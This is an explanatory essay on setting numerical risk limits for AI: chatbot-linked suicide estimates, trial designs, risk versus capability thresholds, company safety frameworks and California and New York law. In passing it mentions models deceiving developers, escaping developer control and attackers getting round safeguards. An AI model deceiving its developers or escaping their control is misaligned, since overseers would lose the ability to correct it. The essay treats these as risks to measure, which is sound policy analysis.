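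It is hard to tell which deaths a chatbot caused. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests using the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. For a suicide, that means judging what a person in despair would have done if a conversation had gone differently. The same conversation might discourage one person from seeking help and persuade another to call a crisis line.

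Prevented deaths are even harder to observe. Someone who calls a crisis line at the chatbot's suggestion and survives does not appear in any record of deaths, and may not know that the suggestion saved their life.

The table shows how many people the imaginary chatbot would kill at several rates. The rates are illustrations, not estimates for any real product.

| Hypothetical deaths caused, per user per year | Deaths caused in a year | Compared with the 120,000 other suicides |
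|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 | 0.01% |

If the chatbot also prevented 1% of the 120,000 suicides, it would save 1,200 lives. At a causal rate of 1 in a million, it would cause the same number of deaths, so the net toll would be zero. The firm could truthfully say that the chatbot had not increased total deaths, even though 1,200 families had lost someone because of it.

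If all 1,200 deaths occurred among 10 million vulnerable users, each of them would face a risk of 120 micromorts a year from the chatbot.

### A study that could estimate the rate

Even a randomized trial that included every user could easily miss the deaths a chatbot causes. Suppose the chatbot causes 1,200 suicides a year and a new safety feature would prevent all of them. If the firm gave the feature to a random half of its users, that half would have about 60,000 suicides in a year and the other half about 60,600. The difference of 600 is only 1.7 times the difference that chance alone would typically produce.

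The study would be far more sensitive if it included only people at high risk. Suppose that 10 million users show signs of suicidal thoughts during the year, that 1 in 500 of them would die by suicide anyway, and that all 1,200 extra deaths are among them. Researchers would then compare about 10,000 deaths in one half with 10,600 in the other. The difference would still be 600, but that would be about four times the typical variation.

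The study could take advantage of a staged rollout:

1. Before releasing the safety feature, the firm lists the users whose conversations show signs of suicidal thoughts.
2. A computer picks at random which half of them receives the feature first.
3. An independent research body matches the list to official death records and counts the suicides in each half, without telling the firm who died.
4. The researchers publish the difference, with a margin of error, whether or not it favours the firm.

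The main ethical difficulty is making the second half wait. If the firm believes the feature saves lives, it can hardly justify withholding it from suicidal people for a year. A three-month delay might be defensible if the firm needs that long to check the feature for faults, but the difference would then be only about twice the typical variation. Researchers could also count hospital admissions for self-harm, which are more common than deaths. As with injuries from driverless cars, this count is a useful guide to deaths only if the feature changes both in the same proportion. Users would also have to agree to let researchers match their accounts to medical records, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

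This study would compare two versions of the chatbot, so it would not measure the total effect of having a chatbot rather than none. To estimate that, researchers could offer free subscriptions to a random selection of people on a waiting list and follow everyone on the list. A cheaper method is to compare how much each person who died used the chatbot in their last week with how much they used it a few months earlier. This compares each person only with themselves, but growing despair may lead someone to use the chatbot more, which would make a harmless product appear to cause deaths.

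### When the victims are not users

A rate per user is a reasonable measure when the users are the people at risk, but it gives absurd results when one user, or the system itself, can kill many other people.

Suppose a model with 1.2 billion users has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping one of them carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, or one for every 120 million users, which looks like an excellent record. The firm then restricts the model to 1,000 vetted specialists, and the yearly chance of an attack falls to 1 in 10,000. The expected toll falls to one death a year, but the rate per user rises 120,000-fold, to 1 in 1,000. A firm judged by this rate could also improve its record by adding harmless users.

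Counting the risk to each person in the world is fairer, because it includes people who never use AI, but it doesn't show how many people a single disaster could kill. Ten expected deaths a year among 8 billion people is an annual risk of 1 in 800 million per person, far below HSE's broadly acceptable level. But HSE's line for accidents at major industrial sites, with its slope of −1, would permit an event that kills 10,000 people only once in a million years. The unrestricted model would exceed that limit by a factor of 1,000.

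Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, may have no user present, so a firm could measure their risk per action instead of per user. If it runs a million copies and each takes 1,000 actions a day, they take 365 billion actions a year. One fatal mistake per billion actions, which sounds like aviation's limit for a single failure condition, would mean 365 deaths a year.

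Some risks also begin before a model has any customers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that an aircraft endangers people only once it flies, whereas developers could lose control of an AI system while still training it. A limit on such risks has to apply to the whole model, or to all models together, over a stated period such as a year.

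### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Most proposals for such limits use one of two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is the highest probability and severity of harm that a firm or regulator will accept. For example, a model might be allowed to add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a firm must add safeguards. For example, it might have to restrict access once its model can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon.

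Koessler and colleagues note that the risk from a model depends not only on its abilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have and how well society is prepared. A capability threshold may therefore be too strict if few people could exploit the ability, or too lax if many could. The advantage of such a threshold is that a firm can test what a model can do much more reliably than it can estimate how many deaths the model will cause.

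Koessler and colleagues argue mainly that risk thresholds deal directly with harm to society, whereas a firm may set a capability threshold for an ability that turns out to be harmless. They also argue that risk thresholds make a firm's decisions more consistent. A firm that states its limits in expected deaths can compare hacking with biological weapons and concentrate on whichever is more dangerous. With only capability thresholds, it might unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for the firm to decide, when a profitable model is ready, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. And because a risk threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, firms have a reason to look for cheaper and better ones.

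The main difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers do not fully understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in public infrastructure. Analysts therefore have to rely on risk models and expert judgement.

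Small errors in those judgements can multiply. Suppose an analyst divides an attack into five steps, estimates the chance that each succeeds, and multiplies the results to get 1 in 100,000. If every estimate were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 1 in 24 million or as high as about 1 in 400. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, but the result would still typically be wrong by a factor of about 12.

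Firms would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts to assess each step of an attack, so that none of them can easily adjust the total. But a group skilled enough for one step is more likely to manage the next, so each expert would have to estimate the chance of success among groups that had already completed the earlier steps.

### Deciding which harms count

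AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and can contribute to almost any harm. Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold might cover harm to users and harm by malicious users, but not harm to workers whose jobs disappear. They suggest measuring risk over 12 months, although building a biological weapon can take several years and might fall outside that period. US nuclear safety goals consider people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk. An AI company serves customers everywhere, so its threshold may have to cover the whole world.

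A threshold also has to be stricter if it covers fewer kinds of harm. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. If an AI company had a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for each of 20 kinds of attack, it could reach a total risk of 1 in 5,000 without exceeding any single threshold.

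Where a danger already exists, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, which is the increase that the model causes. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

It is difficult to choose what to compare the model with. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% without AI, and ten companies each release a model that would raise it to 2%. The models all give the same help, so an attacker needs only one of them. If each company compares its model with a world that already has the other nine, each can report that it adds no risk, even though together they have doubled it. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in this comparison, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others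 will.

Given these difficulties, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates could influence decisions more directly if they become more reliable. They also consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the risk thresholds, because this requires judgements about the value of lives and how cautious to be.

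### Turning a limit into tests and safeguards

Campos and colleagues explain how to connect the two kinds of threshold. The developer starts with a risk tolerance, preferably stated as the probability and severity of harm over a period of time. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score in a hacking test, and a measurable sign that the safeguards work, such as how often people get around them. Whenever the first measure reaches a certain level, the second must reach a matching level. If it can't, the developer stops work on the model until it can.

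The tolerance and the model's abilities together determine how good the safeguards have to be. In this simplified example, 10 groups a year try to use a model to kill large numbers of people:

added chance of an attack per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × extra chance of success with the model's help

The developer's tolerance is 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Extra chance of success with the model's help | Largest share of attempts that may get past the safeguards |
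|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

If each new model is ten times more useful to attackers, the safeguards must become ten times more reliable just to keep the risk the same. Campos and colleagues use this point to argue for an explicit risk tolerance. Without one, the risk can rise with every model, and nobody can tell when it has become too high.

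They also suggest treating the tolerance as a budget. A developer that wants its model to be very good at programming could give more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. This would avoid the problem of 20 separate thresholds, because the shares must add up to one total.

The weak point is the link between test scores and real harm. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, must meet a particular security standard to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They would ask panels of experts to establish such links, but acknowledge that this remains difficult. The calculation in the table has the same weakness, because no test measures how many groups will try or how much a model would help them.

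### What companies promise

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

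None of the twelve companies stated what probability of a given harm it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Meta used words rather than numbers to describe the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread fraud. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, because its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory.

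A limit that gives a number of deaths but no probability allows almost any level of risk. Suppose two companies promise, in identical words, to guard against an event that kills 5,000 people. One accepts a 1% chance of the event each year, which is 50 expected deaths a year. The other accepts a chance of 1 in a million, which is 0.005 expected deaths a year.

The companies also gave no measurable standard for safeguards, such as keeping successful attempts to get around them below 1%. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry.

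The scores need some caution. Stelling and her co-authors carried out the study at SaferAI, which also developed the framework by Campos and colleagues that the criteria are based on, and helped one of the companies, G42, write its document. The study assessed what companies had promised in writing by late 2025, not what they did, and companies revise these documents often. But anyone can check whether a document contains a probability, so the finding that none did depends little on how SaferAI scored the rest.

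### What the laws define as a catastrophe

California and New York have written death counts into law. Under California's SB 53, in the copy published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident. Property damage of more than $1 billion also counts. The model must have done at least one of three things:

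- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's text has the same definition. Both states lowered the figure to 50. New York's original law set the figure at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and an earlier draft of California's bill referred to more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

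| | People harmed | Damage | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Not stated |
| xAI, as of 2025 | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | Not stated |
| OpenAI, as of 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |

Neither state prohibits companies from releasing a model above a certain level of risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they set capability thresholds, and follow what they have published. New York can fine a company that violates its own framework up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that commits to less in its framework therefore has fewer ways to violate it.

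The words "single incident" exclude most deaths linked to chatbots. If a chatbot contributed to 1,200 suicides in a year, each would be a separate incident with one victim, so the total would not count as a catastrophe in either state. Developers must still report some smaller events. If a developer loses control of an advanced model and one person is injured, it has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, while New York allows 72 hours.

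The European Union's AI Act also applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. The Act calls for measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of their "severity and probability", as Koessler and colleagues quote it. That wording requires developers to consider the probability of harm but sets no limit on it.

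### The dispute over aviation and nuclear limits

A regulator could fill the gap with a number from another industry. HSE considered an accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site intolerable if it was likely more than once in 5,000 years. California and New York use almost the same number of victims, so they could in principle adopt HSE's frequency for each model. But if 20 models each had an independent risk at that limit, the chance of such an event would be about 1 in 250 each year.

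Campos and colleagues want AI companies to follow the practice of older industries and justify any significant departure from it. The argument is strongest for the worst harms. Airlines and nuclear operators learned from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from them. AI may also improve faster than safeguards do. If an AI disaster could kill far more people than an air crash, its permitted probability should be lower than that of a crash.

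Aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to each failure condition separately, although Campos and colleagues describe it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A limit on the total risk from AI that copied the number would therefore be much stricter than anything airliners achieve. An hour of flight also has no obvious equivalent in AI.

Acceptable risk also varies between other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The limit for AI could therefore vary by a factor of 100,000, depending on which industry a regulator copied. Limits also reflect how useful an activity is, and the benefits of AI are hard to compare with those of a tunnel or a power station. Shipping regulators have tried to account for usefulness by estimating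 the benefit of aviation per death, using company revenue to measure benefit. Revenue could understate the benefits of AI, because a scientific discovery made with AI might save many lives without adding much to anyone's revenue.

The more basic objection is that nobody could tell whether an AI company had met such a limit. To show from experience alone that an event happens less than once in 5,000 years, a company would need 15,000 years without one. Nuclear engineers get around this problem by analysing how parts fail, using event trees, which follow the consequences of a fault forwards, and fault trees, which trace a disaster back to its possible causes. This works because they have data on how often pumps and valves break. Nobody has similar data on how often a model will deceive its developers, or how often a terrorist will succeed with its help. Attackers, unlike pumps, also look for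 ways around the safety system.

Cohere, one of the twelve companies, excluded some dangers from its framework for this reason, arguing that studies of how likely AI systems are to replicate themselves or act autonomously in harmful ways lack mature methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and notes that most existing standards for managing AI risks were written for narrower systems.

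However, a risk that nobody can estimate may still be large. Suppose two equally credible analysts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 400 and 1 in 24 million. The average of their estimates is about 1 in 800, because the higher one accounts for nearly all of it. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, that is 12.5 expected deaths a year. Someone who decides by expected deaths should therefore be more cautious when the estimates are uncertain. Cohere's reasoning for leaving a danger out could equally justify waiting for better evidence before releasing a model.

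This reply is weak because anyone could block a useful model by producing one alarming estimate. A regulator would need rules about which estimates deserve weight, such as requiring evidence for each step of the supposed disaster. Blocking a model also has downsides, which may include deaths if the model would have helped doctors or researchers.

Some aviation rules, such as the ban on designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, don't depend on a probability. Koessler and colleagues recommend similar principles for AI, such as several layers of defence and designs that fail safely. A regulator could ask a company to switch off each safeguard in turn, in a secure test, and show that the others still stop the model from helping with an attack. The test would not measure how often attackers succeed, and it would miss any flaw that the safeguards share.
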